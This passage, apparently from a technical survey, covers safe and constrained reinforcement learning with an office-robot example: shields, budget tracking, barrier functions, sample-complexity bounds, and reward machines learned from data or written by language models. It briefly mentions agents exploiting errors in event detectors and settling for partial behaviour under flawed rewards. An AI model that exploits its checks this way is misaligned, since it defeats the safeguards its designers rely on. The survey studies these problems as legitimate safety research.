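With θ = 1 everywhere and no discounting, this rules out some versions of policy B. Suppose a fault occurs in one run out of 100 and then causes a cost of 1 on each of the next 100 steps. The expected cost after the fault is 100, so the policy fails. But if the cost of 100 falls on the step when the fault occurs, the expected cost is 1 before the fault and 0 after it, so the policy passes.

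Gan and Mandal's main example carries over to the office. The robot starts in the lobby or the storeroom with equal probability, and both lead to the same corridor. Taking a shortcut there earns a reward of 1 but breaks a decoration. The limit is 0 in the lobby and 1 in the storeroom and corridor. A stationary policy acts the same way in the corridor wherever the robot started, so it can never take the shortcut, and it earns nothing. A policy that remembers the start can take the shortcut after leaving the storeroom, for an expected return of γ/2.

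Allowing memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding even a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but if the policy can use memory, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a near-optimal one that exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. For each state, the algorithm approximates the set of reward and cost pairs that a compliant policy could still achieve. The agent keeps one pair as its target and updates it after every step, so it doesn't have to store the whole history.

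### How a shield works

Budget tracking relies on the agent learning to respect the limit. A shield blocks dangerous actions directly, even while the agent is still learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

1. **Turn the rule into a safety automaton.** Software translates the LTL rule into an automaton whose states are either safe or unsafe. This works for rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "Never break a decoration" qualifies, but "eventually reach the office" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived may still do so.
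2. **Model the environment.** The designer specifies what each action could lead to, without probabilities. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule.
3. **Solve a game.** The environment may choose any outcome that the model allows, and the agent chooses the actions. Starting from the unsafe states, software repeatedly removes every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding the states already removed. The remaining states form the winning region.
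4. **Block actions.** The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

Suppose the office has a corridor of four squares in a row, with a decoration on square 4, which is unsafe. Squares 2 and 3 are polished, so any action there may carry the robot one square towards the decoration. Every action on square 3 could lead to square 4, so the software removes square 3. Every action on square 2 could then lead to square 3, so it removes square 2 too. It keeps square 1, because the robot can still turn back there. The shield blocks the move from square 1 to square 2, so the robot has to stop three squares before the decoration.

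Rules can also depend on the past. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a valve fills a 100-litre tank at up to 2 litres per second and must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training. But an agent trained with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Q-learning still converges if the agent can see the shield's state, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary product MDP.

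In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. The shield took two seconds to compute. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome that can occur, the labelling function reports events correctly, and the robot starts in the winning region. If the designer doesn't know that the corridor is polished, the shield will let the robot walk up to square 3, where it may slide into the decoration.

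A less obvious weakness of the original construction is that the shield blocks nothing once the environment does something the model rules out. The proof covers only environments that fit the model, so the construction counts the game as won at that point. If the robot tries to turn back on square 2 but slides to square 3, which the designer's model rules out, the shield would then let it step onto the decoration. A real system would need a separate fallback for cases the model doesn't cover.

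A model that allows for too many outcomes causes the opposite problem. If any square might be slippery, the winning region may be empty. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore accept a small probability of violation, p:

maximise J(π) subject to P(φ) ≥ 1 − p

Here φ is a safety rule in LTL, so the problem combines a temporal rule with a constraint. It is equivalent to a CMDP on the product of the environment and the automaton, with a cost of 1 when the automaton first becomes unsafe. If that cost is undiscounted, its expected value is the probability of a violation.

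Their shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of violation the agent is still allowed. At each step, the agent assigns every possible next state a budget at least as high as the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the expected next budget can't exceed the current one. The short route past the decoration needs a budget of 1 and the safe route needs 0, so if the office manager allows p = 0.1, the robot may take the short route with a probability of at most 0.1.

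The designer often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If a robot crosses a square 100 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the risk of slipping is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield for the worst probabilities within such intervals. In tests on three environments, with two versions of each, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data was limited. The cautious shields met it, but earned less reward until they had more data. For one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement.

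Each safety estimate in these tests came from only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements, though it assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so in practice it requires a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates shielding for a set of grid worlds, from generating the model to giving the agent a list of allowed actions.

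### Reachability and barrier functions

Solving a game in this way requires a finite number of states. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a counterpart of the winning region. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the requirement. The safety value V(s) is the worst h that the agent will encounter from s if it acts as safely as possible:

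V(s) = minₐ max{h(s), V(next state)}

The agent can stay safe from s exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a decoration 1 metre away and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it is safe. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres, so a collision is unavoidable even before the robot reaches the decoration.

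Outside the safe region, where the agent can no longer avoid a violation, Li and colleagues train it to make the worst violation as small as possible. However, their method estimates V with neural networks, and an error can make an unsafe state look safe. Such errors were rare in their simulated flight tests, but the learned system has no absolute guarantee of safety.

A control barrier function B gives a simpler check. B is positive inside a safe region, and each action must keep it from falling too fast, for example by ensuring that B(next state) ≥ 0.8 × B(current state). B can then shrink towards zero but never become negative. The agent only has to look one step ahead, but the designer has to find a function for which an action that meets this condition always exists. The region it certifies may also be smaller than the one reachability analysis finds.

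*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines reachability with budget tracking, so that whether a state is safe depends on how much budget remains.

### Safety from the first episode

Most constrained training methods aim for a policy that is safe at the end of training and allow violations along the way. Sauté RL is one of these methods, although *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces the violations by adjusting the initial budget during training. Preventing violations altogether requires prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that no policy can be certified as safe if the environment could respond in any way.

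*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit, perhaps one trained on recorded data or in a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

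Suppose the limit is 1, the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.4, and there is no discounting. A familiar action with an estimated future cost of 0.5 brings the sum to 0.9, so the agent may take it. An unfamiliar action has an estimated future cost of 0.3, but the model's uncertainty adds 0.4. That brings the sum to 1.1, so the agent follows the cautious policy instead. As the model improves, the uncertainty shrinks and more actions become available.

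The agent practises in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely earn more by itself.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. This is still a limit on an average, so a single episode can exceed it. The proof also assumes that:

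- random disturbances follow a normal distribution,
- the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast and in how complex a way,
- the cautious policy meets the limit under every plausible model of the environment.

SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than competing methods on two simulated benchmarks, and it worked on a real robot. These experiments used neural networks, for which the assumptions are hard to check.

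Vignola and colleagues avoid the explicit uncertainty penalty, which can make an agent too cautious. They draw M possible models of the environment and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the truth. A sufficient number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the accepted probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error in the initial model, and φ grows as the required accuracy becomes stricter. With illustrative values of n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

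## What does learning under these specifications cost?

Agents often give up reward to stay within a limit, and someone has to write the specification. Training also takes computing time, memory and data. For some goals, no amount of data fixed in advance is enough.

### Computing time

Toro Icarte and colleagues timed their methods for learning with reward machines. The baseline learns on the product MDP, CRM adds counterfactual experiences, and HRM trains a separate option for each transition of the machine.

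| Environment | Tasks | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 1 | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office grid | 4 | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls | 1 | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Moving balls | 10 | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, running laps | 1 | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

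On the grids, the overhead is roughly proportional to the number of updates. At each step, the baseline updates one table entry, while CRM updates one for each machine state and HRM one for each option. The single office task was to deliver both coffee and mail, and its machine has four non-terminal states and five transitions that make progress. On this task, CRM took 4.8 times as long as the baseline, and HRM took 6.4 times as long. With several tasks, both methods also generate experiences for the machines of all the other tasks.

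This overhead is smaller with neural networks, because a graphics processor can handle a larger batch of experiences in parallel. On a single ball-touching task, CRM took only about 10% longer than the baseline. With ten tasks, the batches were too large for parallel processing to help much, and CRM took 7.5 times as long as the baseline.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how long a step in the environment takes. In a simulated grid world, a step takes almost no time. But if a real robot needed one second per move on the office map where QR-Max needed 24,222 steps and R-Max 272,080, QR-Max would need less than 7 hours of driving and R-Max more than 3 days, so a few extra minutes of computing would hardly matter. The baseline can also fail however long it runs, as it apparently did on the HalfCheetah laps.

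### How large the automaton gets

Each automaton state adds another copy of the environment to the product MDP. If a robot must collect several items in any order, the automaton needs a state for every subset the robot could have collected so far. Coffee and mail require four states, while ten items require 1,024, which gives about 110,000 product states on a grid of 108 squares. If the designer fixes the order of the ten items, 11 automaton states are enough.

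In the worst case, an LTL formula does far more damage, because the translation can grow exponentially twice. Software typically starts by building a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess what will happen later. Its states are sets of subformulas, so a formula of length n can produce about 2ⁿ of them. To remove the guesses, the software then tracks every set of states that some sequence of guesses could have reached, which gives up to about 2^(2ⁿ) sets. (This describes the translation for finite runs. Infinite runs need a more elaborate version with similar growth.)

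For a family of formulas that really grows this fast, suppose the office robot reads visitors' badges, each a string of n bits, and then one last badge at the door. The run succeeds if the last badge matches an earlier one:

F (badge ∧ ⋀ᵢ (Xⁱ bit ↔ F (door ∧ Xⁱ bit)))

Here "badge" marks the step before an earlier badge begins, and "door" occurs once, marking the step before the last badge begins. Xⁱ means i "next" operators, ⋀ᵢ joins the conditions for i = 1 to n with "and", and ↔ means both sides are true or both are false. The formula's length grows only as n².

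A deterministic automaton needs a different state for every set of badges the robot could have read before reaching the door. If two sets led to the same state, the automaton would either accept or reject a badge in both cases, even when the badge belongs to only one of the sets.

| Bits per badge | Possible badges | States needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
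| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer states because it can guess which badge will come back and store only that one, but the robot cannot make that guess.

The specifications in most experiments need much smaller automata than this. The reward machine for coffee has two non-terminal states, the one for coffee and mail has four, and the one for running past markers has five. The patrol formula needs three. But large automata cause trouble in practice, as DeepLTL's timeouts on the letter grid showed.

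### Data for reward machines

One measure of data efficiency is regret, the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with an optimal policy. *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gives two algorithms for average-reward tasks that exploit a known reward machine. Their regret bounds improve on those of the baselines by a factor proportional to the number of machine states, and a lower bound shows that little further improvement is possible. Such bounds usually grow as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks as 1/√T. A bound four times smaller guarantees the same average loss after a sixteenth of the steps.

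Trapasso and colleagues instead count what a model-based learner has to estimate. For S environment states, A actions and U machine states, the leading counts are:

- R-Max on the product: S × A × U × m
- QR-Max: S × A × m + S × U

Here m is the number of samples an algorithm takes before it treats a transition as known. QR-Max needs to see each machine transition only once. The experiments used m = 39. With 108 squares, four actions and a four-state machine, the sample counts are 67,392 for R-Max and 17,280 for QR-Max. With a 100-state machine, they are about 1.7 million for R-Max and 28,000 for QR-Max.

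Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts far from optimally on only a limited number of steps, which grows roughly in proportion to its count. But they chose m = 39 by experiment, and the proof requires a much larger m. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the estimated transition probabilities must be accurate to about 0.0006. That takes millions of samples for each state and action, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the fast results.

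Memory can be a limit too. On a 15×15 map, PSRL and OPSRL, which plan with randomly sampled models of the environment, would have needed about 50.6 million table entries, compared with about 204,000 for QR-Max.

### The price of meeting a limit exactly

For CMDPs, the amount of data depends heavily on whether the final policy may exceed its limits slightly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds for both cases. The return must be within ε of the best possible, and H is the length of an episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

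- S A H³ / ε² if the cost may exceed the limit by up to ε (relaxed feasibility)
- S A H⁵ / (ε² ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all (strict feasibility)

The Slater constant ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. The relaxed bound matches a known lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so in the worst case, learning with a slightly flexible limit takes no more data than learning with no limit.

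An exact limit multiplies the bound by H²/ζ². Suppose the office robot has 10-step episodes and may break one decoration in ten runs. The safe route breaks nothing, so ζ = 0.1 and the factor is 10,000. If the limit is one in a hundred, the factor is a million. No policy can stay strictly below a limit of zero, so the bound is then infinite.

The extra factor comes from a safety margin. Because the learner has only estimates of the cost, it plans with a stricter limit, d − Δ. The stricter limit reduces reward at a rate given by the Lagrange multiplier, which can be as high as H/ζ. To lose at most ε, the learner must keep Δ below εζ/H. Estimating a cost to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², so the number of samples grows by a factor of H²/ζ².

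The general bound covers the worst case. In the office example, the multiplier is 0.18, whereas H/ζ is 100. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 would lower the return by only 0.0018, so the robot could use a much larger margin than the one assumed in the general bound.

Still, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ in every environment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves matching upper and lower bounds of S A / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²) samples for discounted problems with strict limits, even when the learner can sample any state and action at will. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/(ε²ζ²) dependence for average rewards. With several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin ζ as the largest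 slack any policy can leave in its tightest limit. One demanding limit can therefore mean that the whole problem needs many samples.

### Goals that no fixed amount of data can settle

These bounds all rely on a discount factor, a fixed episode length or some other assumption that makes long-run behaviour learnable. LTL has no such assumption built in. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask which formulas allow a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For this guarantee, the learner must set the number of samples in advance from only the numbers of states and actions, the permitted loss ε and the permitted failure probability δ. After that many samples, its policy must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

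An example with two states, "decoration intact" and "decoration broken", shows the difficulty. The robot must wait beside the decoration forever without breaking it. On each step it can stand on the left or the right. One side is safe, but each time the robot stands on the other, it breaks the decoration with probability p. It doesn't know p or which side is safe. The robot satisfies the rule with probability 1 if it always chooses the safe side, but with probability 0 if it always chooses the other, because the decoration eventually breaks however small p is.

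Suppose the robot practises for N steps, with a new decoration after each breakage. The chance that it sees no breakage at all is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case it has learned nothing about which side is safe, and a guess is wrong half the time. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the minimum is 22 steps if p is 0.1, 230 if p is 0.01, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. All these environments have two states and two actions, so no number of steps calculated from S, A, ε and δ is large enough for all of them, even if a simulator lets the learner start from any state.

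Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. For any other formula, some run stays undecided no matter how many steps have passed. For example, a robot that hasn't reached the office may still reach it later. In their proof, they turn such a run into a loop that the robot leaves with probability p on each lap. One action leads out of the loop to success and the other to failure, and the robot doesn't know which is which, so the same calculation applies.

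A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rule is "break nothing for the next 100 steps", the total risk on the bad side is at most 100p. When p is below 0.0005, either side is within 0.05 of optimal, so the robot only has to detect larger risks. About 4,600 practice steps on each side are enough. However, the automaton must be larger because it has to count to 100.

The theorem also describes how real algorithms behave. Yang and colleagues ran several published LTL methods on a similar example with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose sharply as p fell.

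Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules. They attribute this to a lack of robustness. A small error in a transition probability changes a discounted return only slightly, but it can change the probability of satisfying a "never" rule from 1 to 0.

They also prove that no discounted reward machine can replace the objective "eventually reach the goal" under all possible transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that is certain to succeed after 500 steps has a return of about 0.007, while a quick route that succeeds one time in ten has a return of about 0.1. Other rewards or discount factors only change how slow the certain route must be before the quick one has the higher return. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the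 entire history.

### Ways round the result

Most responses to the theorem add an assumption about the environment. In the decoration example, 230 practice steps on each side are enough if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a less restrictive quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Every run of a finite system eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and T is the number of steps after which a run has visited every state in that set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. Given T, the number of steps on which the algorithm follows a poor policy grows at most in proportion to S³ A T³ / ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

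In one of their tests, an agent had to visit two squares repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The product had only 12 states and T was 19, but the theorem's formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The program finished in 40 minutes because simulated steps run quickly, and every policy Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. Their other experiment suggested that far fewer samples usually suffice.

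Someone still has to know T. The smallest transition probability gives only a very loose upper bound on T. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, that bound is about 22 billion.

Another option is to change the logic to a discounted version of LTL, in which distant events count for less. If "always" covers a random period of 100 steps on average, a risk of one in a million per step lowers the probability of success by only about 0.0001, so the learner can safely ignore it. The drawback is that a robot that is certain to eventually break the decoration scores almost as well as one that never will.

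*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers a broader class of goals. Roughly, a PAC guarantee is possible if an algorithm can calculate a run's score to any required accuracy from the run's first steps, and can work out in advance how many steps it needs. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but the lottery reward from 2018 does not, because it does not discount ordinary steps and so reaching the office very late can still change the score.

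The impossibility result therefore matters most to designers who want a guarantee in an environment they know almost nothing about. For a robot that will be scrapped in ten years, a rule with a deadline is usually an acceptable substitute for one that covers an infinite future.

### Why feasible deterministic policies are hard to find

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve a CMDP efficiently if the policy may choose actions at random. If the policy must be deterministic, even finding one that meets the limits can be hard. Szepesvári proves this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* by encoding the Hamiltonian cycle problem, such as deciding whether a robot can visit every room in a building exactly once and return to the lobby. No efficient general algorithm is known for this problem.

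Each room is a state and each door an action. The robot earns 1 whenever it leaves the lobby, where it starts, and the discount factor is 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same door out of a given room, so the robot either returns to the lobby every m steps or never returns. If it returns, its total reward is

1 + (1/2)ᵐ + (1/2)²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − (1/2)ᵐ)

In a building with four rooms, a full tour earns 16/15 ≈ 1.067, a loop through three rooms earns 8/7 ≈ 1.143, and never returning earns 1. If two constraints require the total to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15, the only deterministic policies that meet both are full tours. A fast method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore solve every Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly, so finding such policies is NP-hard.

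A robot can avoid the puzzle by randomising. If it chooses the three-room loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise never returns, it also earns 16/15 on average without making a full tour.

The construction depends on very precise limits. With 20 rooms, a full tour and a 19-room loop differ in value by about one part in a million, so this proof gives little evidence that the problem is hard for designers who can accept a slightly larger excess. The problem can still be hard when randomness is allowed. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 result that checking feasibility is NP-hard when the constraints use many different discount factors.

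## Can the specification be learned or generated?

In most of the methods described so far, a person writes the reward machine, programs the event detectors and sets the limits. Software can take over part of this work by inferring a specification from experience or demonstrations, or by generating one from a plain-language description.

### Inferring a machine from experience

Suppose the office robot doesn't know its task. It can detect the events "coffee", "office" and "decoration", and it finds out whether each run succeeded, failed or was still unfinished when time ran out. It can then learn a reward machine in a loop:

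1. Record each run as a trace, which lists the events in order and the outcome.
2. Find the smallest machine that gives every trace the right outcome.
3. Train a policy with that machine.
4. When a new trace contradicts the machine, add the trace to the collection and return to step 2.

Three traces are enough to show how this works:

| Trace | Events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | unfinished |
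| 2 | coffee, office | success |
| 3 | coffee, decoration | failure |

A one-state machine that never ends the episode fits trace 1. Trace 2 contradicts it, because "office" completed the run there but not in trace 1. The machine must therefore have been in a different state just before "office" in each trace. The smallest machine that fits both traces moves from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee" and from u₁ to success on "office". It has no transition for decorations, so trace 3 contradicts it too, and the learner adds one from u₁ to failure.

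The learned machine is almost the same as the office machine, but it still lets the robot break a decoration before fetching coffee. The robot will discover this mistake only by breaking one. Having to violate a rule to learn it is a serious drawback when the rule is about safety. The loop also relies on someone or something to judge each run. If that judgment is wrong, the learned machine will contain the same error.

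Step 2 is a search problem. A constraint solver can use a yes-or-no variable for each possible transition, such as "coffee leads from u₀ to u₁". It searches for values that give each pair of state and event exactly one next state and give every trace the right outcome. If no machine with one state works, it tries two, and so on. Another approach starts with a separate path for each trace and merges states as long as the outcomes stay correct.

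In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues developed the first of the main learning methods, which uses discrete optimisation. In 2020, Xu and colleagues used a constraint solver in a method called JIRP, while Gaon and Brafman tried active learning and state merging. In 2021, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues introduced ISA, which learns the machine as a set of logical rules and provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps. All four methods assume perfect event detectors. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* shows that a version of the loop can also learn symbolic reward machines.

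The smallest machine can leave out a required step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office that the robot can reach only by way of the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office succeeds, so the learner drops coffee from the task. If the building later gets a second door, the robot will arrive without coffee.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine using only the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task, without outcomes or event detectors. If the agent turns towards the office at a junction after one history and towards the coffee machine after another, the two histories must lead to different machine states. A solver searches for event labels and transitions that separate the histories in every such pair.

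Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to S × U² steps are enough, where S is the number of environment states and U is the maximum number of machine states. For 108 squares and three machine states, that is 972 steps. There are far too many histories of that length to collect, so they also developed a version that requests longer histories gradually. Even with complete data, several machines can make the same behaviour optimal, so the learned machine is guaranteed to match the original's behaviour only in the same environment.

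### Generating a machine from a description

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) generates reward machines from a written task description and a picture of the environment. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments, writes the reward machine, Python code for the event detectors and a short instruction for each machine state. Another model, or a person in its place, criticises the result over several rounds. The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned about picking up a blue key when a new task also requires it.

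On three hard grid tasks with keys and doors, the agent with a generated machine earned a nearly perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it also learned to mine a diamond, which requires wood, stone and iron first. These results are averages over only three training runs.

A person had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of tasks:

- One machine didn't allow for the agent dropping a key after picking it up.
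- Another gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from.
- On robot-arm tasks, the reward values led the agent to settle for behaviour such as grasping an object without moving it to its destination.

The robot-arm error is the most worrying for safety because the events were right and only the numbers were wrong. For another 1,000 tasks, a language model evaluated reward machines that other models had generated. Larger models scored better, but the evaluator could have missed the same kinds of mistakes.

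*RM-VLM* also replaces the detector code, which in ARM-FM relies on access to the environment's source code. A language model writes the list of events and the machine, and a vision-language model examines images to decide which events have occurred. The researchers used Gemma-4-31B for both jobs. They generated ten machines for each of 12 tasks, and 114 of the 120 were equivalent to an expert's version on event sequences of up to 15 steps. The other six were malformed in ways that software can detect automatically, such as one event leading to two different next states.

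The prompt made a large difference. All 120 machines were correct when the researchers supplied the events and asked the model to break each task into subtasks, but only 87 were correct when they asked for the whole machine at once. The failures included all 30 attempts at three robot-arm tasks whose steps could be done in several orders, such as opening a drawer and a window.

The researchers then used the expert's machines to train agents from recorded data, so the success rates below test the vision model's labels but not the generated machines.

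| Task | Best method without a reward machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three colours in order, avoid triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm: open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot arm: close and lock the drawer and window | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3D room: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

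Labelling errors account for most of the failures on the closing task but very few of those in the 3D room, since the agent failed there in 42% of episodes even with perfect labels.

### When the event detector makes mistakes

The original experiments with reward machines used perfect detectors, but even a good detector can be unreliable when the event it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* considers a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, in an office where 2 of the 108 squares have coffee. In 10,000 visits to random squares, the robot would be at a coffee machine about 185 times, and the sensor would detect it about 183 of those times. The sensor would also give about 98 false alarms on the other squares, so only 65% of its detections would be correct.

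If the robot treats every detection as certain, a false alarm moves the machine to "has coffee", and the robot then earns a reward for going to the office without any. One remedy is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. After each step, the update is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ)

where the sum runs over all machine states u and event sets σ for which the machine moves from u to u′. After one detection, the belief in "has coffee" is 0.65. The policy takes the belief as an input, so it can learn to act differently when it is unsure.

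This update treats every reading as independent evidence. If the robot stays on the same square and the sensor keeps reporting coffee, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. But if something on that square causes a false reading every time, the extra readings provide no new information.

RM-VLM improves the belief by using the detector's measured error rates and facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't open. The benefit was large on three of the four robot-arm tasks:

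| Task | Labels treated as certain | Belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer, open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Someone has to label some runs correctly to measure the detector's error rates. Those rates describe ordinary behaviour, but an agent may learn to seek out situations in which the detector is wrong.

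Learning the machine itself from unreliable labels is harder, because one false detection can contradict a correct machine. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, draws ten possible traces from each run according to the event probabilities. It then looks for a machine that minimizes the sum of its size and the penalties for traces it fails to explain. Prob-IRM can therefore leave an unlikely trace unexplained instead of adding a state. When the machine's predictions of success and failure become too inaccurate on average, Prob-IRM learns a new one.

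The main tests varied only the accuracy of the sensors for the first required events, which were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM performed about as well as a handwritten reward machine on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at all three levels. ISA did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. An agent with a recurrent network never solved the office tasks consistently.

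With sensors that were 80% reliable, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If each required detection is independently correct 80% of the time, the chance that all of them are correct falls from 51% for three locations to 33% for five. For a sequence of four locations, the search for a machine also took longer, using 27% of the training time at 80% reliability compared with about 0.2% with perfect sensors.

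Another test used trained classifiers as detectors. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations. The safety rule depended on the decoration detector, which was the least reliable. Both the learned and the handwritten machines led to suboptimal policies.

All these results assume that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded or failed. A person could provide that judgment, but would have to do so for every training run.

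Umili and colleagues address the case where the designer has the automaton but no event detectors. They turn the automaton into a layer of a neural network, so that errors in the predicted outcome also train the part that recognises events. However, outcomes alone may not identify every event. For example, if a task requires a pickaxe and a gem in either order, the network could swap their labels and still predict every outcome correctly.

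### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Algorithms can also learn safety constraints from demonstrations by someone who already follows them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward is known and looks for constraints that explain why the demonstrator accepted less reward than was available.

Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method for learning bans from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator chooses a run with probability proportional to exp(βG), where G is the run's return and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A ban removes some runs, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The method repeatedly adds the ban that most increases the probability of the demonstrations, and stops when the increase becomes too small.

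Suppose an office has three routes: the 6-step route over a decoration, the safe 10-step route and a 20-step route through the mail room. A person takes the 10-step route five times. With γ = 0.9 and β = 10, the possible explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Probability of five safe runs |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.00005 |
| Breaking a decoration costs 1 | 0.60 |
| Breaking a decoration is forbidden | 0.61 |
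| Decorations and the mail room are both forbidden | 1.00 |

The data strongly suggest that something keeps the person off the short route, but they don't establish whether it is a strict ban or a penalty. The difference matters if another route has a one-in-five chance of breaking a decoration. A strict ban would rule out that route, but a robot with a penalty of 1 takes the risk to save four steps, as the first section showed.

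The most probable explanation also forbids the mail room, although the demonstrator may have had no reason to go there. Requiring a larger improvement before adding a ban would avoid this mistake but could miss a real ban on a place that is rarely useful. If the demonstrator always takes the best permitted route, the data are the same whether or not the mail room is forbidden, so more runs of the same errand don't help.

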